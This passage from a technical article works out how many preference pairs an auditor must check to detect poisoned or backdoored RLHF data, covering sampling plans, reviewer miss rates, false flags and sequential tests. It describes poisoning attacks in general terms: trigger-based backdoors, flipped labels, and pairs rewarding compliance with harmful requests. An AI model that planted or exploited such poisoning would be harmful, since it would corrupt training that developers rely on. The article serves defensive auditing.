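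The bottom row can be checked without a formula. A single poisoned pair is in the sample with probability n/N, so the auditor has to read 95% of the dataset for a 95% chance of seeing it. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) gives a real case. Its test set has 3,145,728 examples, and the task is to expose ten faulty models, one of which errs on a single example. Catching all ten with 95% probability takes a random sample of 3,010,601 examples, or 95.7% of the set. Ten well-chosen examples would also expose all ten models, but choosing them requires knowing where the errors are.

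### Does a larger dataset need a larger sample?

Dividing the sample-size formula by N gives n/N ≈ 1 − β^(1/D), which does not depend on N. For a fixed number of poisoned pairs, the auditor must therefore read almost the same share of the dataset whatever its size. For 250 poisoned pairs, that share is 1.2%. If the contamination rate is fixed instead, the rule of three shows that the number of checks barely changes with N. For the same reason, an opinion poll needs hardly more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

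| Pairs in the dataset | Checks if 250 poisoned pairs are harmful at any size | Checks if 0.25% is harmful at any size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 118 | 1,128 |
| 100,000 | 1,190 | 1,190 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,910 | 1,197 |

It is still unknown whether the number of poisoned pairs matters or their share of the dataset. For a million pairs, the answer makes a tenfold difference to the reviewers' workload. An auditor who wants to be covered either way has to use the larger figure in each row.

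### What the plan does at other levels of poison

A sampling plan's chance of detecting poisoning rises with each additional poisoned pair, without a sudden jump at the target count. Its operating characteristic curve plots the chance that the audit passes a dataset against the number of poisoned pairs in it. For the plan with 1,190 checks, the curve starts at 100% for a clean dataset, drops steeply at first and then flattens towards zero. The chance of passing halves with roughly every 58 additional poisoned pairs.

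With 25 poisoned pairs, the dataset passes 74% of the time. An attacker who can do harm with 100 pairs would get them through 30% of the time. With 250 pairs, the dataset passes 5% of the time, as designed, and with 500, about 0.25%. Attacks on PPO seem to require thousands of poisoned pairs, and a dataset with that many has practically no chance of passing.

A dataset with only ten poisoned pairs fails this audit about 11% of the time, so finding one poisoned pair doesn't prove that there are 250. European guidance on animal disease, *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, makes the same point. If every test is negative, officials can conclude with a stated confidence that infection is below their chosen threshold, but one positive test doesn't show that it is above the threshold. Rejecting the dataset still makes sense, because a confirmed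 case of tampering shows that someone had both access and a motive.

### Why one find is enough to reject

Factories often accept a lot even when the sample contains a few defects. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, show why with lots of 1,000 parts, where the buyer accepts a 10% risk of receiving a lot that is 3% defective. A plan that allows no defects in the sample needs to sample only 75 parts. But the factory's normal output is 0.45% defective, so 28.7% of normal lots would fail, and inspectors would then have to check every remaining part. On average, they would inspect 340 parts per lot. Allowing two defects in a sample of 170 gives the buyer the same protection, but only 4.2% of normal lots would fail, and inspectors would check an average of 205 parts per lot.

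Poison is different because a normal dataset contains none. A flawless reviewer finds nothing in a clean dataset, so the zero-acceptance plan never rejects one. Tolerating a poisoned pair or two would therefore prevent no false rejections, and it would require a larger sample. In the running example, a plan that passes datasets with at most one find needs about 1,880 checks instead of 1,190 for the same 5% risk. This argument weakens once reviewers flag honest pairs by mistake.

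### Where these plans come from

Acceptance sampling grew out of the inspection of telephone equipment. In their 1941 paper, Dodge and Romig date its central idea, a fixed limit on the chance of accepting a bad lot, to work at the Bell System in 1924. The US military adopted the method later, although Klie and colleagues credit it with the first use. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), the need to check wartime supplies gave the method a large boost, and Bell Laboratories staff, including Dodge and Romig, were heavily involved in the early plans, which evolved into a series of military standards.

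The military plans generally allowed some defects. The handbook *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Plans* offered an alternative meant to protect the buyer at least as well with less inspection. The US Defense Department has since cancelled its standard, but aerospace companies, medical device makers and others still use the handbook.

Two international standards cover zero-acceptance plans, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed both in 2024. Under *Acceptance sampling procedures by attributes* (2017), a lot fails if its sample contains even one faulty item. *Combined accept-zero sampling systems and process control procedures for product acceptance* (2017) includes "data or records" in its scope, so it would cover a preference dataset. According to its introduction, sampling alone can be an inefficient way to demonstrate quality, and suppliers should control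 their production process instead. For preference data, that would mean controlling and logging who can add pairs or edit the file.

The best-known standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (third edition, January 2026), fits this problem less well. It starts from an acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defective items a buyer will tolerate over a series of deliveries. That works for buying parts such as screws, but few developers would accept an average percentage of deliberately poisoned pairs. For a single dataset with a chosen target count, calculating n from the exact formula is simpler than looking for a suitable table.

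The telephone engineers also made two assumptions that fit preference datasets poorly. The 1941 paper assumes that inspectors never overlook a defect, as this calculation does. Both papers assume that inspectors check the rest of the lot when a sample fails. That is tedious but possible for a box of relays. In the running example, it would mean reading the other 98,810 pairs, so a developer would probably return or discard the dataset instead.

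### What a pass means

Dodge and Romig knew that buyers would rather have a guarantee that only a small share of the lots they receive are bad. But they explained in 1929 that this share depends on both how often the producer submits bad lots and how often the inspector passes them, and that without solid information about the producer, any figure for how often it submits bad lots might mislead. They therefore limited only the chance that the inspector passes a bad lot.

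The 5% in an audit of preference data is limited in the same way. To convert it into the probability that a dataset is contaminated despite passing, the developer needs Bayes' rule and a prior, the probability of contamination before anyone looked at the sample.

Imagine 1,000 datasets from comparable suppliers, of which 10% contain 250 poisoned pairs each and the rest contain none. Of the 100 contaminated datasets, about 5 pass. All 900 clean ones pass too. Among the 905 that pass, 5 are contaminated, which is about 0.6%. If π is the prior, the general formula is

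P(contaminated, given a pass) = πβ / (πβ + 1 − π)

The risk that a dataset is contaminated despite passing all 1,190 checks depends heavily on the prior. If 1% of datasets are contaminated, the risk is 0.05%. If half are, it is 4.8%, and if 90% are, perhaps because the supplier is already under suspicion, it is 31%.

The prior also has to account for how many pairs an attacker poisons. Suppose the contaminated 10% contain 50 poisoned pairs each instead of 250. About 55 of those 100 datasets would then pass, and a pass would lower the risk of contamination only from 10% to 5.8%. The 0.6% figure applies only if attackers don't use small doses.

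Veterinary officials face the same problem when they declare a country free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Officials test a sample instead, and some then apply Bayes' rule. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* combined sampling results from Georgia and Armenia with prior probabilities to calculate the probability that this viral disease of sheep and goats was absent. There seems to be no published record of how often suppliers' preference datasets are poisoned, so the 10% above is only illustrative.

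Winkler and colleagues show that a "neutral" prior, one that favours no particular contamination rate, does not get around this when the count is zero, because different neutral priors give different answers. After 1,190 clean checks, a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.25%, in line with the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, gives about 0.16%. Before any checks, both priors put a 50% chance on more than half the dataset being poisoned, which is implausible. They also give zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, although many datasets presumably contain no poison. A prior based on a rough but honest guess about the supplier is more useful than either.

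Winkler and colleagues also warn against reusing the upper limit as an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that seemingly cautious maximum in Bayes' rule gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate gave 5.3%, almost three times as high. In the running example, 0.25% is likewise the highest contamination rate that remains reasonably plausible after a pass, and a developer who uses it as the actual rate in a later calculation may underestimate some other risk.

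## What if reviewers miss poison or flag honest pairs?

The figure of 1,190 checks is based on reviewers making no mistakes, but real reviewers miss some poisoned pairs and flag some honest ones. Misses usually raise the number of checks by a manageable factor, unless reviewers can't see the attacker's kind of poison at all. False alarms can be a bigger problem, because a few poisoned pairs are hard to notice among many honest pairs flagged by mistake.

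### Independent misses

Suppose that a reviewer has sensitivity s and that each miss is independent of the others, as if the reviewer tossed a weighted coin for every poisoned pair. A particular poisoned pair then exposes the attack only if it is in the sample (probability n/N) and the reviewer recognises it (probability s). The miss probability becomes

P(miss) ≈ (1 − s·n/N)^D

For a given poison rate, the chance of finding poison depends only on the sensitivity s times the sample size n, so halving the sensitivity doubles the sample needed. The running example needs about 1,190/s checks, which is 1,490 at a sensitivity of 80%, 2,380 at 50% and 11,900 at 10%. Below a sensitivity of about 1.2%, even a reviewer who reads all 100,000 pairs has less than a 95% chance of recognising at least one of the 250 poisoned pairs.

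The same factor of 1/s appears in search theory. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, consider inspectors looking for a single item, such as one container of contraband on a ship. If inspectors draw containers at random and may reopen them, the average number of inspections needed to find the contraband is proportional to 1/s. If they open each container only once, they may never find it. The model leaves out false alarms and assumes that a second look at a container is as likely to succeed as the first.

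Even on that generous assumption, second readings are a poor use of time. Two independent reviewers with a sensitivity of 50% would together catch 75% of the poisoned pairs they both read. They would need about 1,590 pairs, or 3,170 readings, whereas reading each pair once takes 2,380. Reading one pair twice gives a combined sensitivity of s(2 − s), which is always less than the 2s from reading two different pairs once each. A second reviewer is worth adding mainly if they notice kinds of poison that the first one misses.

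### Blindness to a whole type of poison

Misses often aren't independent. In an experiment in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. For one kind of display, they missed a target both times in 4.8% of cases, about what independent misses would produce. For another kind, the figure was 17.8%, because some targets were consistently hard to see.

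The poisoned pairs in an attack usually share a design, such as one trigger or one style of answer. A reviewer who misses the first for a reason will probably miss the rest for the same reason. Let q be the chance that the reviewers are blind to the type of poison the attacker chose, and suppose that they otherwise recognise every poisoned pair. Then

P(miss) ≈ q + (1 − q)(1 − n/N)^D

With q at 20%, the 1,190-check plan has a miss probability of 24% instead of 5%. Increasing the sample to 2,722 pairs lowers that probability only to 20.1%. Detection power can't exceed 80% even if the reviewers read the entire dataset.

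The average sensitivity here is 80%, the same as for a reviewer who independently misses one poisoned pair in five. For that reviewer, 1,490 checks would be enough. To plan an audit, the auditor therefore needs to know not only the average sensitivity but also whether the reviewer's misses are scattered or include every pair from a particular attack.

An attacker who mixes recognisable and unrecognisable poison gives up some of this advantage. If reviewers can recognise only 125 of the 250 poisoned pairs, a sample of 2,367 pairs still gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. The dangerous case is an attack in which reviewers can't recognise any of the poison. The attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite, which got past a forewarned model judge, was close to that case.

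### How consistently people judge preference pairs

Nobody seems to have measured directly how often experts recognise poisoned preference pairs. For flipped marks, the nearest evidence is how often people agree about which answer is better. Suppose a reviewer picks a winner without seeing the recorded mark, then flags the pair if the two differ. If the reviewer agrees with an honest mark with probability a, they miss a flipped pair with probability 1 − a and flag an honest one with the same probability.

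Published agreement rates vary widely by task. In *TaP* (2025), people comparing answers to 300 prompts agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, above the 60–75% that the paper uses as a comparison. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56% agreement on which argument was more persuasive, barely better than chance. People are also inconsistent with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

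Excluding weak preferences doesn't remove the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had marked each pair, and set aside the pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent. People still disagreed about the winner in about 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000.

At an agreement rate of 80%, a reviewer would flag four in five flipped pairs, but also one in five honest ones. Backdoor pairs could be easier or harder to recognise than flipped pairs, depending on how visible the trigger is and whether the reviewer reads far enough to reach it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators tend to skip the later part of an answer, especially in the answer they reject.

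Reviewers can miss more poison if they see the recorded mark before choosing. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers asked 50 people to compare answers and, in 200 trials, presented the answer a participant had rejected as the one they had chosen. Some participants didn't notice the swap and justified a choice they hadn't made. An auditor can reduce this risk by hiding the mark until the reviewer has chosen.

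### The low-prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. The effect matters here because an audit sample from the running example contains about one poisoned pair in 400.

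Even experts miss more targets when targets are rare. In a breast screening study summarised in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of cancers when the images were part of ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be inflated. Most of the experiments used prevalence rates of 2–5%, and very few went below 1%, where a preference audit would be.

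The best evidence at such low rates comes from a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) found that players detected rarer items less often, with detection following the logarithm of item frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The contamination rate in the running example, 0.25%, falls between those two frequencies. At a sensitivity of 27%, the audit would need about 4,400 checks. However, the players weren't paid experts, and searching images is a different task from judging text.

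There is less evidence from text, and it is less consistent. In an experiment with simulated office e-mail, each participant handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks succeeded significantly more often at 1%. But Harvard (2018) describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which participants reviewed written research proposals as if they sat on an ethics committee. As the researchers made unethical proposals rarer, participants began to call harmless ones unethical.

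Caruso and colleagues think feedback explains much of the difference. People who learn after every decision whether they were right find out how rare targets are, and they stop expecting them. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time tend to widen their idea of what counts as a target. Reviewers of preference data seldom learn whether they were right, so rarity could make them miss more poison or flag more honest pairs. An auditor has to measure the reviewers' own miss rate instead of using one from baggage screening.

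### Measuring sensitivity with planted pairs

The usual way to measure how often reviewers miss poison is to plant test items. The auditor writes some poisoned pairs, mixes them unmarked into the sample, and counts how many the reviewers find. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in airports, where software projects an image of a fake weapon into the X-ray of a traveller's bag and supervisors track how many of these images each screener detects.

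If the reviewers find all k planted pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident that their sensitivity is at least 0.05^(1/k). For 59 planted pairs this bound is 95%, because reviewers with 95% sensitivity would find all 59 only 4.8% of the time, and less sensitive reviewers would do so even less often. If the reviewers find 58 of 59, the bound falls to about 92%. To keep it at 95% despite one miss, the auditor needs to plant 93 pairs.

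With a sensitivity of at least 95%, the running example needs about 1,250 checks instead of 1,190. But the certificate can now be wrong either because the reviewers were lucky with the planted pairs or because the sample missed the real poisoned pairs. If each risk is 5%, the total can be almost 10%. Limiting each risk to 2.5% keeps the total to 5%, but it requires reviewers to find 72 out of 72 planted pairs and make about 1,540 checks.

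Planting poisoned pairs can also change how well reviewers perform. With 59 planted pairs among about 1,250 others, a reviewer sees poison in 4.5% of pairs instead of 0.25%. Becker and colleagues tested this effect with students searching for a letter T among letters L. Extra targets, with feedback after each one, improved detection of the ordinary targets without increasing false alarms.

In their second experiment, 160 participants looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, participants got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that planted targets draw attention to items that look like them. The benefit of planting targets over other precautions is also doubtful, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity beyond what two readers achieved.

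A perfect score on 59 pairs with nonsense triggers therefore gives no assurance about pairs that promote a company or reward bad medical advice. Planting 59 pairs for each of five types would take 295, so it is more practical to plant fewer pairs of each type and cover many types. Finding all five of five planted pairs supports a sensitivity of only 55%, but at that level the audit needs about 2,160 checks, which is still manageable. Extra checks don't help if reviewers can't recognize a type at all, but the planted pairs will reveal this because reviewers will miss all five.

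The auditor can only plant types of poison that somebody has thought of. The 20% chance of blindness in the earlier calculation therefore has to come from a judgement about how likely an attacker is to use another type, perhaps one made to look ordinary.

### Honest pairs that look poisoned

The background flag rate, b, is the share of honest pairs that a reviewer marks as suspicious. It tends to be higher for reviewers who are quick to suspect poison. In the e-mail study *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants threw away 66% of phishing messages but also 22% of genuine ones. Those who handled phishing well tended to do worse on genuine mail (correlation −0.29).

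Safety data can produce far higher rates. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label each answer in two widely used datasets as safe or unsafe.

| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer judged unsafe | Rejected answer judged safe | Pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 49,388 | 6.6% | 87.2% | 3,969 (8.0%) |
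| PKU-SafeRLHF | 43,452 | 82.2% | 2.1% | 6,962 (16.0%) |

Kumar and colleagues attribute these figures to how annotators labeled the data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the label shows which answer is safer, but both may be harmful. In HH-RLHF, the rejected answer is often the less helpful one. For example, when one prompt in that dataset asks for a senator's home address, the preferred answer is willing to help and the rejected answer refuses. An attacker who wanted a model to comply with harmful requests would write the same kind of pair.

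The judge was a model, but its mistakes probably don't explain the high rates. In a check on 200 other answers, it matched human labels 93% of the time, and 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe answers that it labeled safe.

A reviewer told to flag every pair with a harmful preferred answer would flag about 3,260 honest pairs in HH-RLHF, more than ten times the number of poisoned pairs in the running example. A zero-acceptance plan applied to these raw flags would reject practically every dataset. At a background rate of 6.6%, a clean dataset has at least a 95% chance of failing within 44 checks, and at 82.2%, within two. Even at 1%, a sample of 1,190 would contain about 12 honest pairs that look suspicious, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 100,000.

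### A plan that allows some flags

If flags are unavoidable, the auditor can count them and reject the dataset only when there are too many. The standard tool is a two-point plan, named for the two flag rates the auditor specifies. The acceptable rate, p₀, is what a clean dataset produces, and the rejectable rate, p₁, is what a dataset with the target count of poisoned pairs produces. The auditor also chooses α, the risk of rejecting a dataset at the acceptable rate, and β, the risk of passing one at the rejectable rate, which is the miss probability. These four numbers determine the sample size and the most flags a dataset can have and still pass.

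Suppose that reviewers flag 1% of pairs in a clean dataset and recognise every poisoned pair. With 250 poisoned pairs, the flag rate rises to about 1.25%. For large samples, the number of flags approximately follows a bell curve, and the required sample is

n ≈ (z_α·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β·√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value exceeds with the chosen probability. For a risk of 5%, z is 1.645. With flag rates of 0.01 and 0.0125 and both risks at 5%, the formula gives about 19,200 checks. A clean dataset would produce 192 flags on average and a poisoned one 240, and the auditor rejects the dataset if there are more than 214.

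That is sixteen times the 1,190 checks needed without false alarms. To see why, let δ be the excess, meaning the amount by which poison raises the flag rate. In n checks, poison adds about nδ flags. The number of flags from honest pairs varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(nb) when b is small. The auditor can tell the two datasets apart only if the added flags exceed this variation by some factor k, so that nδ ≥ k√(nb). Squaring and rearranging gives

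n ≥ k²·b/δ²

With both risks at 5%, k is 3.29 and k² is 10.8. This simpler formula gives about 17,000 checks, which is slightly too few because the number of flags varies more in the poisoned dataset. Doubling the background rate roughly doubles the required sample size, but halving the target count quadruples it, instead of doubling it as in the zero-acceptance plan.

The calculation so far treats the dataset as infinitely large. When a sample covers a sizeable part of the dataset and includes no pair twice, the number of flags varies less, so a smaller sample is enough. If n₀ is the uncorrected sample size and N is the number of pairs in the dataset, the corrected sample size is n₀/(1 + n₀/N), which reduces 19,000 to about 16,000.

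| Background flag rate | Checks for 250 poisoned pairs, uncorrected | Checks for 250, corrected | Checks for 100, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11,000 | 9,600 | 37,000 |
| 1% | 19,000 | 16,000 | 53,000 |
| 2% | 36,000 | 26,000 | 68,000 |
| 5% | 84,000 | 46,000 | 84,000 |

The correction assumes that a reviewer would flag the same pairs on every reading. If some flags depend on the reviewer's mood or attention, reading more of the dataset doesn't remove that variation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people reversed about a third of their preferences within three days, so the realistic sample size for a 1% background rate is somewhere between 16,000 and 19,000.

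Counting disagreements works much better against large attacks. The reviewer who agrees with 80% of honest marks flags 20% of honest pairs and 80% of flipped ones. With 250 flipped pairs, the flag rate rises by only 0.15 percentage points, and the uncorrected formula gives about 770,000 checks, nearly eight times the dataset. But in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, flipping marks without a trigger had little effect until about a quarter of the data was flipped. Flipping that many would raise the flag rate from 20% to 35%, which takes fewer than 100 checks to detect.

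### When the background rate is uncertain

The two-point plan assumes that the auditor knows the background flag rate. If clean datasets from this kind of supplier have flag rates anywhere between 1% and 1.25%, an observed rate of 1.25% could come from 250 poisoned pairs or from a clean dataset with unusually careless annotators. A larger sample measures the rate more precisely, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

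More generally, suppose the auditor knows the background rate b only to within plus or minus u. To avoid rejecting clean datasets, the limit on flags has to allow for a rate of b + u. To catch poison when reviewers flag unusually few honest pairs, the audit has to detect a rate of b − u + δ. The gap between these two rates is δ − 2u, which replaces δ in the formula. If u is δ/2 or more, there is no gap and no sample is large enough.

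In the example, the auditor has to know the 1% background rate to within less than 0.125 percentage points. Even an uncertainty of 0.05 points raises the uncorrected sample from 19,000 to about 53,000. Measuring the rate to within 0.05 points, with 95% confidence, would itself take about 150,000 readings of pairs known to be clean.

The auditor can't rely on rates from other datasets, because those rates vary too much. Kumar and colleagues' two rates differ by more than 75 percentage points, and the disagreement rates in *Diverging Preferences* differ by 15. Rates may also vary between batches, annotators and topics within a dataset. For 250 poisoned pairs in 100,000, raw flags are therefore unlikely to support a certificate, even with 19,000 checks.

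### Having experts adjudicate the flags

The better remedy is to investigate each flag. A first reviewer marks anything suspicious, and an expert adjudicator decides whether someone tampered with the pair. The auditor rejects the dataset only if the adjudicator confirms a case of tampering. If the adjudicator never mistakes an honest pair for a tampered one, the zero-acceptance plan works again and the required sample size returns to about 1,190/s.

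The sensitivity in that formula is now the product of the two reviewers' sensitivities. If the first reviewer flags 90% of poisoned pairs and the adjudicator confirms 80% of those, the combined sensitivity is 72% and the audit needs about 1,650 checks, still less than a tenth of the two-point plan's sample. At a background rate of 1%, the first reviewer would send only about 17 honest pairs to the adjudicator. At HH-RLHF's 6.6%, that rises to about 110, and at PKU-SafeRLHF's 82.2%, to nearly 1,360. With a rate that high, the first reviewer rules out few pairs and needs a better definition of "suspicious".

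Adjudicators also see a higher share of poisoned pairs. In the running example with a 1% background rate, about one flagged pair in five is poisoned, compared with one in 400 in the sample. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect, but the effect may return when most flags are false. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first picked the item most like the target and then decided whether it was a target. The effect reappeared in the second decision.

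The adjudicator must very rarely confirm an honest pair as poisoned. For a clean dataset to pass 1,190 checks at least 95% of the time, the whole process may wrongly confirm no more than about one honest pair in 23,000. If the first reviewer flags 1% of honest pairs, the adjudicator may wrongly confirm only about one in 230 of those. If the first reviewer flags 6.6%, the limit is about one in 1,500.

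Such accuracy is plausible when tampering leaves evidence beyond the pair itself. An adjudicator who suspects a trigger phrase can search the file for it and check whether the preferred answers change whenever it appears. Records of who wrote or edited a pair can also help, if the supplier kept them. A single flipped mark leaves much less evidence. Without an edit history, an adjudicator who demands proof of tampering will dismiss it as an honest mistake. Sensitivity to that kind of poison then falls towards zero, however carefully the first reviewer reads.

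## Does checking one pair at a time save work?

The plans so far fix the number of checks before the audit begins. An auditor can instead look at the results after every pair and stop once they are conclusive. In the running example, if an expert confirms each suspected find, this cuts the average from 1,190 checks to about 380 when the dataset is poisoned but saves no checks when it is clean. If the auditor only counts raw flags, stopping early cuts the work from about 19,000 checks to between 9,000 and 10,000, whether or not the dataset is poisoned.

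### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In a sequential test, the auditor decides after each item whether to stop or continue. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one for quality control during the Second World War and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald's test compares two exact descriptions of the dataset, such as "no poisoned pairs" and "250 poisoned pairs". After each check, the auditor calculates the likelihood ratio L, the probability of all the results so far if the dataset is poisoned divided by their probability if it is clean.

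If the checks are independent, each one multiplies L by a factor, so it is easier to work with ln L and add. Each flagged pair adds ln(p₁/p₀), and each unflagged pair adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative, where p₀ and p₁ are again the flag rates of a clean and a poisoned dataset.

The auditor rejects the dataset when L rises to an upper boundary and passes it when L falls to a lower one:

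reject if L ≥ (1 − β)/α, pass if L ≤ β/(1 − α)

As before, α is the risk of rejecting a clean dataset and β is the miss probability. If both are 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* derives these boundaries. Any run of results that ends at an upper boundary B is at least B times as probable with a poisoned dataset as with a clean one. Summing over all such runs shows that the chance of rejecting a poisoned dataset, 1 − β, is at least B times α. Setting B to (1 − β)/α gives approximately the intended risks, with a small error because L usually jumps slightly past the boundary instead of landing on it.

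By Wald's lemma, the expected number of checks is the average final value of the running total divided by its average change per check. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error risks as low needs fewer checks on average, whichever of the two descriptions is true.

### Stopping at the first confirmed find

If the reviewer never errs, or if an expert checks every flag and never confirms an honest pair, a clean dataset can't produce a confirmed find. A single confirmed find therefore makes L infinite, and the auditor can reject at once. This gives the same verdict as reading all 1,190 pairs in the sample, but sooner.

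Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number* gives the expected number of checks for such a plan, where θ is the contamination rate and n is the most pairs the auditor will read:

expected checks = (1 − (1 − θ)^n)/θ

With θ at 0.25% and n at 1,190, an auditor who stops at the first poisoned pair checks about 380 pairs on average. Without the limit of 1,190, the average would be 400. Half of all audits of such a dataset find a poisoned pair within 277 checks. With 2,500 poisoned pairs, the average number of checks falls to 40. With only 25, it is about 1,030, because most of those audits reach the limit without finding a poisoned pair.

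If reviewers independently miss one poisoned pair in five, the average for 250 poisoned pairs rises to about 475 and the limit to 1,490.

A clean dataset still needs all 1,190 checks. If the first n checks find nothing, the likelihood ratio L is the probability of that result in a dataset with 250 poisoned pairs, divided by its probability in a clean dataset. The first is the miss probability for n checks and the second is 1, so L equals the miss probability. This plan never rejects a clean dataset, so α is zero and the lower boundary is 0.05. L reaches that boundary at check 1,190, where the fixed plan also stops.

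A different stopping rule wouldn't reduce the number of checks a clean dataset needs. Every check of a clean dataset gives the same result, so any rule that depends only on the results always stops after the same number of checks. Stopping before 1,190 checks would leave the miss probability above 5%.

The overall saving therefore depends on how often datasets are poisoned. If one in ten datasets contained 250 poisoned pairs and the rest contained none, the average audit would take about 1,110 checks, a saving of 7%. A developer should still plan for the full 1,190 checks, because an audit may not stop early.

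### Counting flags one at a time

The saving is larger when the auditor has only raw flags. The earlier two-point plan needed about 19,200 checks to keep both risks at 5%, with a background flag rate of 1% and the poison adding 0.25 percentage points.

In Wald's test for the same problem, a flag adds ln(0.0125/0.01), or 0.2231, to the running total. An unflagged pair subtracts 0.00253, so one flag cancels about 88 unflagged pairs. The average movement per check is

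clean: 0.01 × 0.2231 − 0.99 × 0.00253 ≈ −0.000272

poisoned: 0.0125 × 0.2231 − 0.9875 × 0.00253 ≈ +0.000292

The boundaries are at plus and minus ln 19, or 2.944. For a clean dataset, the total ends at the lower boundary 95% of the time and at the upper one 5% of the time, so the final total averages −0.9 × 2.944, or −2.65. Dividing that by the average movement per check, using unrounded values, gives about 9,750 checks. The same calculation for a poisoned dataset gives about 9,060.

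In practice, the auditor can prepare a list of limits on the number of flags.

| Pairs checked | Pass if flags are at most | Reject if flags are at least | Expected flags, clean | Expected flags, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9 | 36 | 20 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 70 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 126 | 100 | 125 |
| 20,000 | 211 | 238 | 200 | 250 |

This test typically halves the number of pairs that need checking. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) compared it with a fixed sample in an idealised model where evidence builds up in very small steps. The average saving was 51% when both risks were 5%. Whenever the two risks were equal, the average saving was between 36% and 75%, but it reached 70% only when each risk was about two in ten million.

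The savings differ between clean and poisoned datasets when the two error risks are unequal. By Doerks and colleagues' formulas, an auditor who tolerates a 5% chance of missing poison but only a 0.1% chance of rejecting a clean dataset would save about 73% of the work on clean datasets and 43% on poisoned ones. As the limit on false rejections gets stricter, the saving on poisoned datasets shrinks towards 5%.

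These figures treat the checks as independent, which isn't strictly true because the auditor never reads a pair twice. If the auditor calculates L from the exact probabilities for drawing without repeats, the limits on the error risks still hold, but the formula for the expected number of checks is only approximate. As with the fixed plan, that number should be somewhat lower when the auditor reads a sizeable share of the dataset.

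Even with this saving, the test needs 9,750 checks, about eight times the 1,190 needed when an expert adjudicates the flags. Sequential testing also doesn't correct for an uncertain background rate. If honest pairs in a clean dataset were flagged 1.12% of the time instead of the assumed 1%, the dataset would fail this test about half the time.

### When the test runs long

Wald's test is quickest when the true flag rate is at or beyond one of the two rates the auditor specified. Between them, flagged and unflagged pairs nearly cancel out, so the running total takes longer to reach a stopping threshold. The worst case in this example is a flag rate of about 1.12%, which corresponds to roughly 120 poisoned pairs. Audits at that rate average about 15,400 checks, and more than a quarter would need over 19,200. Even with a clean dataset, about one audit in ten would need more than 19,200 checks.

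Stricter error risks make this worse. If both were 0.1%, the worst-case average number of pairs checked would be about 25% higher than the fixed sample size. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, this problem led Kiefer and Weiss to ask which test keeps that worst-case average as low as possible. Lorden's method uses a third rate between the clean and poisoned rates and runs two tests at once. One tests the clean rate against the middle rate, and the other tests the poisoned rate against the middle rate. The audit stops when either test rules out the clean or poisoned rate. If the middle rate is well chosen and the error risks are small, the worst-case average is close to the lowest possible.

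A simpler remedy is to cap the number of pairs checked. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the size of the corresponding fixed sample and applying that sample's limit on errors. The auditor then knows in advance the most pairs the audit could require, but the cap slightly changes the error risks unless the auditor adjusts the boundaries to match.

### A trial on annotated text

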